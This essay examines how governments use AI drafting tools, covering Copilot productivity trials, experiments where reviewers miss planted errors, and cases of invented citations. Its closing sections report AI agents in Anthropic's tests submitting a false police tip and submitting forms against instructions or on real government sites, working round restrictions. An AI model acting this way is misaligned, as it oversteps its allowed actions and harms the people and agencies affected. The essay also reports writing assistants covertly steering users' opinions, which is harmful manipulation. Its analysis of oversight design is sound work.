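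Respondents estimated the time they saved each day by choosing a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Evaluators used the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. This limits the effect of extreme answers but cannot correct for people who misjudge how long the same work would have taken without Copilot. The experiment also had no comparison group. In a statement published by the UK Parliament (2025), the government told MPs that the experiment used a "robust methodology". That description is fair for the counts of how many people used Copilot and liked it, but the 26-minute figure is only an average of respondents' own estimates.

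The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers the same months in more detail. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff. About a third of licence holders returned a week-long diary recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

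The department corrected these estimates for discarded drafts and for tasks that people took on only because they had Copilot. If a user thought a report would take 40 minutes unaided and finished it in 15 with Copilot, the diary recorded a saving of 25 minutes. If she then threw the draft away, evaluators recorded a loss of 15 minutes instead. They also counted the time spent on the extra tasks as a loss. After these adjustments, most uses still saved a little time, with the largest savings on written work. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that emails and report summaries were among the tasks that went faster, but that quality and accuracy varied a good deal between tasks.

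Because diaries can be wrong, evaluators also watched six Copilot users and five non-users carry out tasks. The groups were too small for a reliable estimate, but watching them was a sensible check on the diaries. The department found no evidence that the time savings had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed an improvement. Small savings spread across a day may be lost, or go into work that the evaluation did not measure.

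The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group of 2,535 staff without licences, then adjusted for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, and 25 minutes on writing emails. Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

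Asking non-users about their own work is better than asking users to imagine a day without Copilot. But both groups reported on themselves, and the department has no figures from before the trial. Licences went to volunteers and staff nominated by colleagues, and some of them may already have been faster workers. The better method may not explain the difference between 26 and 19 minutes, because this trial covered only central office staff in one department and ran until March 2025.

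The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) describes an Australian trial in the first half of 2024, before any of the British ones. Participants estimated that they saved about an hour when they summarised text, wrote first drafts or searched for information. Fewer than half reported saving at least half an hour on emails and messages, perhaps because some staff had trouble using Copilot in Outlook. Microsoft released 60 updates to Copilot between the start of the trial and the evaluation, so these figures, like the British results from late 2024, are now mainly of historical interest.

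### Who counted the time spent checking

Colorado's measurement included the drafter's own checking, because the clock kept running while the adjudicator read and edited the draft. The other trials dealt with checking less directly:

| Trial | How evaluators measured time | Who judged quality | Checking and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templer and Jackson | Anecdotes | Experts and managers | No figure |
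| Magesh and colleagues | Recorded by the software | Specialists who did not know the author | Drafter's editing included |
| Government Digital Service | Users' estimates | Users | Not separated from the total |
| Department for Business and Trade | Diaries and a few observed tasks | Mainly users | Unused drafts counted as lost time |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Estimates by users and non-users | Users and non-users | Not separated from the main estimate |
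| Digital Transformation Agency | Users' estimates | Users | Users said it reduced the savings |

None of the main time figures includes time spent by a second official. If the drafter saves 24 minutes and the manager who clears the letter spends ten minutes more than before, the office has saved 14 minutes, but a survey of drafters will still show 24. The manager may well need that extra time. In Australia, participants almost always had to edit Copilot's output for its audience or context, and up to 7% said the tool made some activities slower.

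Poor references also make checking slower. Australian users found that Copilot often retrieved outdated or irrelevant documents and listed no more than three sources, without showing why it had picked them. In the British cross-government trial, some staff tried Copilot agents that answered questions from a folder of files, and the agents had trouble identifying which files they had used. When the source of a sentence is unclear, a reviewer has to search for it, trust the sentence or delete it. Newer versions may cite their sources better, which an office can test with little effort by asking a reviewer to trace every commitment in a few drafts to its source.

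The evaluations also give some idea of how much staff checked AI output. At the Department for Business and Trade, users reported hallucinations, and the evaluation found that how much people checked Copilot's output varied by user and type of task. In Australia, 61% of managers in one survey could not confidently tell which work came from Copilot. MBIE's checklist applies only to AI-drafted letters, so a manager may not know when to use it unless drafters label those letters.

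## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors in AI drafts

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting errors in drafts and counting how many get corrected. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) did this with 20 primary-care doctors in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. The doctors worked through a simulated inbox of patients' messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors that could affect a patient's care. The doctors left about two-thirds of these errors in place. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty reply unchanged.

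Together these figures mean that in roughly a quarter of cases a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. A doctor might shorten a paragraph or add a warmer greeting without checking the medical advice. A department that used edit counts to judge whether staff were checking AI drafts would record those cases as successful reviews.

### How far doctors' messages resemble government letters

Like these doctors, a correspondence officer is a busy professional who is supposed to check an AI-drafted reply to a question against a file before sending it. Patients also tend to do what the reply tells them, as the head teacher does when her letter says "must".

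The doctor is usually the only reader, and she knows both the patient and the medicine. A minister's reply passes through several people, some of whom know less about the subject than the policy team. Government letters also follow approved wording more closely, so a reviewer has a definite text to compare the draft with, and usually has days to do it. The two-thirds figure therefore may not hold in a ministry, but it is strong evidence against assuming that an expert who signs a text will notice its errors.

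Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored an average of 73%, compared with 85% for the other half. All 44 doctors had taken 20 hours of training in AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output.

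In everyday work, clinicians don't use most AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the software logs of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts raised the share used from 12% to 20%. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, so they had more text to look at.

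*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of these tools, found that clinicians who use a draft nearly always edit it. This seems to conflict with the simulation, where many doctors changed nothing. Those doctors had no real patient to worry about, so they may have skimmed more. The edits in live use may also have had little to do with errors. The review found that AI drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so some of the edits were probably cuts.

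Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors might spend more time correcting an AI draft than writing a reply from scratch. If the same is true in a government office that bought its drafting tool to save time, reviewers can save that time only by checking less.

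Reviewers cannot catch some errors by reading only the draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a test by Tse and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered messages sent from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or another adult had written the message, the model recognised this 76% of the time. In fewer than 1% of cases, it disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. The same difficulty arises when an MP writes on behalf of a constituent. A reply that confuses the two can be fluent and factually correct but still tell the MP something private, and the reviewer will notice only by checking the incoming letter.

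### Officials and algorithmic advice

The doctors' missed errors are not enough to show automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less carefully than a colleague's. People also miss errors in colleagues' drafts, and Biro and colleagues did not test whether the doctors would miss the same errors in replies written by a human. To isolate automation bias, researchers have to give two groups the same material and tell only one that it came from a machine.

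Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission if she accepts "must" in the draft when the briefing in front of her says "may". She makes an error of omission if the draft leaves out the briefing's exception for small schools and she does not notice. Omissions are probably harder to catch in a letter, because there is no wrong sentence to draw her attention.

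Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three Dutch experiments to test whether people follow algorithms more readily than human experts. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and were told that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, and the third, with 1,345 civil servants, gave the same result.

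The second experiment did find a different bias. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. In that scandal, the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm's risk scores.

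This is good evidence that officials do not automatically defer to software. It is less reassuring about letters, because participants had the prediction and the contrary evidence side by side, while someone reviewing a letter may have to search a 200-page briefing for the evidence against a sentence. Trusting machines and colleagues equally can also do harm if officials trust both too much. An official who misses 40% of the errors in any draft, whoever wrote it, has no automation bias, but if AI drafts contain twice as many errors as her colleagues' drafts did, she will miss twice as many.

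*‘Just like I thought’* describes another experiment, in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. For drafting, this means that a reviewer's knowledge protects against some errors but not others. If a draft wrongly says that schools must keep old tablets, an official who knows that schools may give them away will probably notice the error, but one who has always believed that schools must keep them will see the draft as confirmation.

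### Green's case against relying on human oversight

These experiments bear on a broader dispute about whether governments should treat human review as a safeguard. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Some forbid software from making decisions alone, while others protect an official's discretion to overrule it or require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms, but Green argues from the experimental evidence that people generally cannot.

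He also argues that the requirement itself causes harm. Suppose a department finds that one draft in 20 contains a serious error. It would never let the software send those letters directly. Once it adds that "an official reviews every draft", the project can go ahead, even though the tool is no better and nobody has measured how many of the errors the official catches. If a bad letter then goes out, the department and its supplier can blame the official who should have stopped it, who probably had no say in buying the tool or in how many letters she had to check.

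Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that task and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply is that much of the evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An official can't look up the answer to that, but she can compare a letter with an approved line. The Colorado trial supports this reply, since adjudicators clearly improved the AI's questionnaires when they had the claim in front of them and no backlog. The argument supports tools that show reviewers the source much more strongly than tools that leave them to find it.

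An imperfect check is better than none if the department would have used the tool anyway, but Green's point is that it might not have. In that case, the new arrangement should be compared with the old process, in which people wrote the letters and other people checked them. If 2% of letters go out with a serious error under the new arrangement, that is an improvement only if the old process let through more than 2%. None of the three British records discussed earlier gives an error rate for letters under either process.

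A third objection is that requiring public approval for every tool that drafts acknowledgements would take a great deal of effort for little benefit, and could push staff towards chatbots that nobody has approved. This seems a fair criticism of the second stage of Green's proposal when the letters are routine, but not of the first, because testing whether reviewers catch errors in letters takes a few hours. A department that has not done this testing has little basis for telling the public that human review makes the tool safe.

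### When the assistant changes the writer's mind

In the cases so far, the reviewer knew the correct answer or could check it in a file. In the fifth case described at the start, an official with no view on a question signs the answer that a draft happens to give, so there is no correct answer to check the draft against. The closest evidence on this case comes from experiments on co-writing.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to favour one side. Participants with the assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control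 group to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

Laziness explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards the assistant's side, but those who took four to six minutes still moved about half as far.

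When surveyed afterwards about their own opinion, 45% of participants who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, which psychologists call a small effect, and the critical assistant shifted it by 0.19. Even among participants who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% thought it had influenced their argument.

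The assistant seems to have steered participants rather than persuaded them by argument. Its influence was already visible in their first sentences and stayed about the same throughout, whereas the effect of an argument would probably grow gradually. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing.

A later project tested the effect on more political questions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, from a team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of the bias. According to Digital Watch's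 *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions also moved opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did, which fits the idea that taking part in the writing matters.

Unlike these volunteers, officials write on behalf of a department and are used to keeping their own opinions out of it. Where an approved line exists, they already have a position to set against a slanted suggestion. The experiments are more relevant where there is no line and an official has to form a view to answer. Jakesch and colleagues also deliberately made their assistant strongly one-sided. A ministry's tool could lean one way unintentionally, for instance because most of the old letters in its store are refusals, but that lean would probably be weaker and have less effect.

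All this complicates the claim that the signatory "intended" the text. Suppose a school asks whether it can lend its tablets to pupils over the summer. No policy covers this, and the official who replies has never thought about it. As she types, the tool suggests a sentence about the risk of loss, then another saying that the school should keep the tablets on site. She agrees, finishes the letter and signs it. If someone later asks whether she meant to tell the school that, she will honestly say yes. But if the tool had suggested allowing the loan, she might have given permission and defended that decision just as sincerely.

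Colleagues influence one another in the same way, and people still assume that an official who took advice meant her decision. But she can ask a colleague for reasons, and she usually knows that the colleague has a view, whereas most participants in these experiments did not know that the assistant was slanted. A single slanted tool can also push hundreds of officials in the same direction. Their agreement would then look independent but be weak evidence that the policy is sensible.

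### Eight hundred letters a month

The Department for Education expects its tool to handle 800 letters a month. It has not published the share of drafts that contain material errors or the share of those errors that reviewers miss, so the percentages in this example are invented. If 5% of drafts contained a material error, meaning one that changes what the recipient is told to do, is promised or needs to know, 40 drafts a month would be faulty. If reviewers missed 40% of the errors, they would correct 24 of those drafts and send the other 16.

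| Scenario | Letters | Drafts with an error | Errors missed | Faulty letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 800 | 5% | 40% | 16 |
| Twice as many letters | 1,600 | 5% | 40% | 32 |
| Worse drafts | 800 | 10% | 40% | 32 |
| Better drafts | 800 | 1% | 40% | about 3 |
| More careful reviewers | 800 | 5% | 10% | 4 |
| Reviewers who miss two-thirds | 800 | 5% | 67% | about 27 |

The three numbers are multiplied together, so if the other two stay the same, halving any of them halves the result, and a department could choose whichever costs least to reduce. In practice, though, they affect one another. Doubling the number of letters without hiring more reviewers leaves less time for each letter, so reviewers will probably miss a larger share of errors, and the total will then more than double.

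Better drafts may also make reviewers less attentive. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading a letter is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 50 good drafts in a row has a similar reason to expect no errors in the next one. If errors fell from 5% to 1% of drafts and the share missed rose from 40% to 60%, about five faulty letters would go out each month, far fewer than 16 but more than the three in the table. The experiment also suggests that simulations with many planted errors may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice.

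The office sees only the 24 errors that its reviewers correct. It would see the same number if 3% of drafts contained an error and the reviewers caught every one. A manager who reports that staff corrected 24 drafts last month has shown that review catches some errors, but cannot tell from that count whether 16 others got through or none did.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

In the Cornell Tech experiments, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but "nothing helped", Naaman told Scientific American. Training has had mixed results. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues trained participants in a flight simulation to recognise automation bias. The participants then followed fewer wrong instructions from the software, but they were just as likely to overlook problems it did not report. Similar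 training might help staff who review letters to catch a wrong "must", but not to notice a missing exception.

Explaining why the software produced an answer made no difference to how far the Dutch police officers trusted its recommendations. Highlighting particular words may work better if the software picks the right ones. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested this with 30 programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. The programmers worked faster and made better-aimed edits when the tool highlighted the parts of a program that a person would probably want to change, but saw no benefit when it highlighted the parts to which the model had assigned the lowest probability. Highlighting low-probability words could therefore miss errors in official letters, because a model can assign a high probability to the wrong verb. A drafting tool could instead highlight every "must", "may"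 and "will" and show the approved sentence beside it, but nobody seems to have tested this on government correspondence.

Some designs force people to think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for a meal. Depending on the design, participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or click to ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's answer and explanation straight away, though they still accepted some. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants also liked these designs least, so an office that lets its staff choose the tool they like most may catch fewer errors.

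The first of these designs would suit letters that no approved line covers. The official would write one sentence stating her decision before the tool showed her a draft. Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking participants for their opinion in advance, because stating a view might have committed them to it. In an office, that commitment might be a useful protection, although it would also make an official slower to change her mind when the draft was right.

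Planted errors can be used in daily work as well as in experiments. Airport security software already inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, partly to keep screeners alert. A drafting tool could similarly plant errors in some letters, as long as it blocked those letters from being sent. The department could then also estimate the share of errors its reviewers miss, which it doesn't currently know. If reviewers caught 12 out of 20 planted errors, the best estimate would be that they miss 40%, but with so few letters the true figure could plausibly be from about 20% to 64%. With 100 planted errors and the same success rate, the range would narrow to roughly 30% to 50%.

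Adding a second reader may not reduce the number of missed errors. Skitka and colleagues also compared people working alone with two-person crews, and the crews made just as many errors. Two people who look at the same screen, and know that the other is looking, may each check less. If two readers each missed 40% of errors independently, both would miss only 16%, and the 16 faulty letters a month would fall to between six and seven. For their checks to be independent, the readers in an office would need to work separately, without the second knowing what the first had changed.

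Two readers who work separately can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first finds 24 errors in a month's drafts and the second finds 20, including 12 that the first also found. The first reader caught 12 of the second's 20, or 60%. If that rate holds for all errors, her 24 are 60% of the total, so there were about 40. Together they found 32, so they missed about eight. The estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same kind of error, such as a changed verb in an otherwise perfect paragraph.

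## Recorded cases of false documents, mistaken notices and unauthorised messages

Recorded cases can show which step failed and who noticed the error, but not what share of errors reviewers miss, because errors that nobody notices go unrecorded. Researchers who plant errors in drafts, by contrast, know how many there are to find. In some recorded cases, officials published references that a language model had invented. In others, officials sent real notices to the wrong people, apparently without using AI. More recently, AI agents have submitted messages that nobody had approved.

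### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's communications department published a draft national policy on artificial intelligence in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal. At least six of the 67 academic sources cited in the draft did not exist. The draft proposed an AI commission, a regulator and an ombudsperson, among other new bodies. The Cabinet had approved it for public comment on 25 March, and people had until 10 June to respond.

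People outside the government found the false citations. *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe* reports that the news outlet News24 investigated after a letter flagged six sources as fictitious. According to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*, editors at three academic journals told News24 that their journals had never published the articles cited. The journals were real, so anyone skimming the list would have seen familiar titles in the usual format.

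The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after publication. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he says the most plausible explanation is that the draft included AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified. The department then suspended two officials while it investigated. TimesLIVE's *Two officials suspended over AI-generated draft AI policy* (2026) goes further and describes the whole document as compiled using AI. The difference matters because the main text contained the proposals, and the public explanations do not establish how much of it a model wrote.

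In September, Malatsi told Daily Maverick (2026) why he had missed the false references. He said he had given the department robust feedback on the substance of the policy from the first draft onwards, but "we didn't interrogate the bibliography". He said he had taken it for granted that officials would do their work honestly and declare any use of AI.

It is reasonable for a minister to leave the references to others, since he probably has more important work, but somebody still has to look them up. At five minutes each, one official could have searched for all 67 sources in under six hours. Malatsi promised consequences for those responsible for "drafting and quality assurance", so the department evidently expected somebody to check the document before it reached him. Either that check did not cover the references or the person doing it missed the false ones. The Cabinet's approval brought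 in more senior readers but did not add a check on the sources.

If the drafters had declared that they used AI, reviewers would have known where to look. They would still have needed to find each article itself, because a mention elsewhere is no longer good evidence that a source exists. Another paper's bibliography may contain the same invented title. The Next Web cites a study in *Nature* which found that 2.6% of papers from 2025 had at least one reference that a model may have invented, compared with 0.3% of papers from the year before.

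The formal withdrawal also took time. ITWeb (2026) reports that the notice cancelling the draft appeared in a Gazette dated 12 June, two days after the comment deadline. Anyone who relied on the Gazette alone could have spent weeks preparing a response to a policy the minister had already abandoned. An office that corrects an official text needs to reach the people who received the original, and a press statement may not reach them.

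The draft invited comments and bound nobody, and its proposals may have been what officials wanted, so it was not an unintended directive. The main harm was delay and lost trust. An expert panel is now helping to rewrite the policy, and Malatsi hopes to take a new draft to the Cabinet by the end of March 2027, about a year after the Cabinet approved the first.

### Other invented sources

Within days, a second South African department had the same problem. On 3 April 2026, the Cabinet approved a Department of Home Affairs white paper (a formal statement of government policy) on citizenship, immigration and refugees. News24 then found more than 100 fabricated entries in its reference list, and the department suspended two officials.

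The department defended the policy itself. According to *Two South African Home Affairs Officials Suspended After AI Hallucinations Found*, the department's first review suggested that somebody had generated the references and added them afterwards, and that the main text did not cite them. The department therefore withdrew the list and kept the white paper. That seems fair, because a policy can represent the government's position even if its bibliography is worthless. Still, a long list of sources suggests to readers that officials consulted them.

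The department's explanation also leaves unclear when somebody added the list. If it was before 3 April, the Cabinet approved a document with false references. If it was later, the department published material that the Cabinet had never seen, and ministers could not have caught the errors in their review. Comparing the published text with the approved one would show which happened.

Home Affairs hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also promised to add AI checks and declarations to its approval process. Few offices search their old documents like this. TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026) notes that the two cases raised questions about how widely South African policymakers use AI without checking its output. A review of past documents could help answer them, but it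 would not cover ordinary letters, where journalists are less likely to notice a mistake.

In July 2026 a South African labour court halted a disciplinary hearing against three employees of the Matjhabeng municipality. Moyo (2026), in *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*, reports that the judge found prima facie evidence (enough to need an answer, but not a final finding) that the hearing's chairperson may have relied on legal authorities invented by a language model. The employees are challenging two of the chairperson's rulings, and the hearing cannot continue until a court considers the challenge.

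The chairperson may have meant every word of those rulings, in which case they were not unintended directives. But if the chairperson reached a conclusion because of a non-existent precedent, the model influenced the decision as well as the wording, and removing the false citation would leave the ruling without its reason. This resembles the case of the official with no view of her own who signs whatever answer a draft gives, except that here the draft would also have supplied false grounds for the answer.

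Governments can also publish invented sources in reports they commission. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After publication, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and it agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed. A department that commissions a report like this has to check the finished text without knowing how the supplier wrote it, so it would help if contracts required suppliers to declare their use of AI and provide a copy of every source.

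Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used generative AI in 2024 to draft a proposal on mobile phones in schools, and the draft cited studies that did not exist. Bishop said she had noticed the problem and sent board members corrected citations before they voted. The Alaska Beacon, a news site, found that some false references remained in the version the department later distributed. The false references came closer to an instruction to staff in this case, because the board's resolution told the department to prepare a model policy restricting phones in schools.

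The board presumably wanted those restrictions, so this was not an unintended directive either. Bishop knew the draft contained invented sources and was looking for them, but some remained after the correction. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation also edited some drafts without removing the error. Once a reviewer finds one invented reference, it is safer to discard the whole list and rebuild it from sources that somebody has opened.

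### Mistaken notices without AI drafting

Government offices were sending wrong instructions long before they had language models, and a fair judgement of AI drafting has to account for that. Three American cases from 2025 are especially relevant because the notices told people to leave the country, stop working or reorganise a university. The officials who explained these notices did not blame a language model for any of them.

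In April 2025 the Department of Homeland Security emailed people who had entered the United States on parole, a temporary permission to stay. The emails said the department was ending their parole and that they should leave, in many cases within seven days. Some emails reached US citizens, including an immigration lawyer born in Massachusetts. US Customs and Border Protection said it had used the email addresses migrants supplied, and that some had given the address of a citizen helping them. It said it would deal with mistaken notices case by case.

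A reviewer could have read that email without finding anything wrong, because the wording was what the department intended. The mistake was in matching people to addresses. To catch it, someone would have had to compare the mailing list with a record of who owned each address, or at least treat an address that appeared in several migrants' files as a warning sign. Correcting the notices case by case also left much of the work to the recipients. A citizen knows that she does not need parole, but a migrant with another valid right to stay might be less sure and leave.

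In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the Department of Health and Human Services sent layoff notices to staff at several agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A union said that about 1,300 CDC employees received notices and that the agency withdrew about 700 of them within roughly a day. In a court filing, a department official said that 1,760 people had received notices when the department had meant to lay off 982. He attributed the difference to "data discrepancies and processing errors". By these figures, about 44% of the notices were wrong.

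The CDC could correct its mistake quickly because it knew who had received the notices and hundreds of people complained at once. Neither applies to a single letter with one wrong sentence. The size of the error also suggests a simple safeguard. If software is about to send 1,760 notices and the approved decision covers 982 people, it can hold them all until someone explains the difference.

The letter to Harvard is harder to classify because people inside the government gave different accounts of how it came to be sent. On 11 April 2025 three federal officials sent the university a list of demands about its hiring, admissions and governance. Harvard publicly refused three days later, and within hours the government froze about $2.2 billion in grants. The New York Times then reported that some officials had described the letter as unauthorised. Some people inside the government said it had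 been sent too early, and others said it was meant only for internal circulation. The White House stood by the letter and did not withdraw it.

If nobody with authority had decided to send the letter, it was an unintended directive when it went out on 11 April, but by 14 April the government was treating the demands as its own. The university could not have known whether the letter was intended, because it was on official letterhead and carried three signatures. An office that discovers it has sent such a letter can admit the mistake or adopt the contents, and adopting them may be less embarrassing. This makes unintended directives harder to count, since the office's later statements are often the main evidence of what it intended. The next section discusses a related question that came before the courts, about a computer-generated letter from Australia's tax office.

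The parole and layoff cases resulted from faulty data about recipients, and in the Harvard case the mistake may have been the decision to send. All three could have happened with a well-worded draft. An office that asks staff to read AI drafts closely but doesn't change its mailing lists or sending process could still make these mistakes. The risk grows if software also does the sending.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

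On 9 October 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, published a report about AI agents that had acted on real websites during its internal tests. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and performed them. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings, and submitted a false tip.

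The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page did not describe a suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Anthropic said that, judging from the transcript, the model seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

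The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but none about forms. A person would probably know not to submit a practice entry to a homicide inquiry, even without a rule against it. Anyone who controls an agent with a list of forbidden actions has to think of every harmful action in advance. A list of permitted actions is safer, because software can block everything that is not on it.

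In another test, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted the form several times because it wrongly predicted that another confirmation page would follow. A written rule requiring sign-off can fail in the same way, because an agent with the right instruction can still misjudge which button sends the message. Software that blocks every submission until a named person releases it prevents this error.

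Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes a test in which an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times during the test, the copy did not open or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the form on the real government website instead. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) reports that an Anthropic agent sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications during internal tests, one at first and then 19 more, none of which were processed. The two articles may describe the same submissions, but Anthropic kept the names of most of the affected organisations confidential.

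Anthropic groups most of these actions under "persistence", which it defines as cases where Claude cannot complete a task and "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). This definition fits the practice form better than the false tip, where no restriction blocked the model. An agent that works around restrictions needs firm technical limits, while one that takes a task too literally also needs a clearer explanation of the task's purpose.

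### What the case means for government mail

The tip was sent to a government rather than by one. It carried no official authority, and the police had no duty to act on it. It went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, and the police did not explain why. Even if it had got past the filter, staff would have had to review it before passing it on. The department said a tip is "a lead to assess -- not an established fact".

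People tend to trust official letters. A head teacher who receives one from her funding department doesn't ask for corroboration before she obeys it. A false message from a government agent would therefore get much less scrutiny from its recipients than the false tip did, so more of the checking has to happen before it is sent.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Anthropic had transcripts of what the model did and staff who could interpret them. A ministry that kept only the final letter would find it much harder to work out what had happened. In 72 days, someone who received a mistaken letter could cancel a plan, miss an appeal deadline or move abroad.

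The case is much weaker evidence of how often a government agent would make such a mistake. A ministry would give its agent a narrower job than inventing tasks for random websites, and would probably use a newer model than Haiku 4.5. Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic's report does not measure how often agents elsewhere behave like this. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

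Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards work reliably. It said its new measures blocked every reported case in testing. That is encouraging, but the measures were designed after those incidents, so the result doesn't show whether they would stop a new one. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the White House now requires AI companies to notify affected parties about incidents involving their models. As officials described it, the rule covers companies, so it may not help someone who receives a mistaken letter from a department's own tool.

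### New Zealand's plan for ministerial letters

New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, plans to move from drafting with Copilot towards using agents. Templer and Jackson describe an "end to end" system for ministerial correspondence, built from a series of more advanced agents. The Government Digital Delivery Agency is developing it with MBIE and holding workshops with other agencies to find out what they need. Testing is due to start in November 2026.

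"End to end" could describe a system that sorts an incoming letter, finds the relevant policy, writes a reply and leaves it in a folder for an official, or one that also sends the reply. Templer and Jackson recommend mandatory sign-off for Copilot drafts over the next six months. They do not explain how it would work with agents, or whether the software would block a letter that nobody had approved.

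For the next one to two years, Templer and Jackson also recommend a "multi-agent review system", in which agents presumably check one another's work. Such checks could help catch errors that software can detect by comparing a draft with a fixed source, such as a wrong name or a "must" where the approved line has "may". They would be weaker if all the agents relied on the same documents, because a draft based on a superseded policy would still match its source. At least one check has to start from the incoming letter and include an independent search for the current policy.

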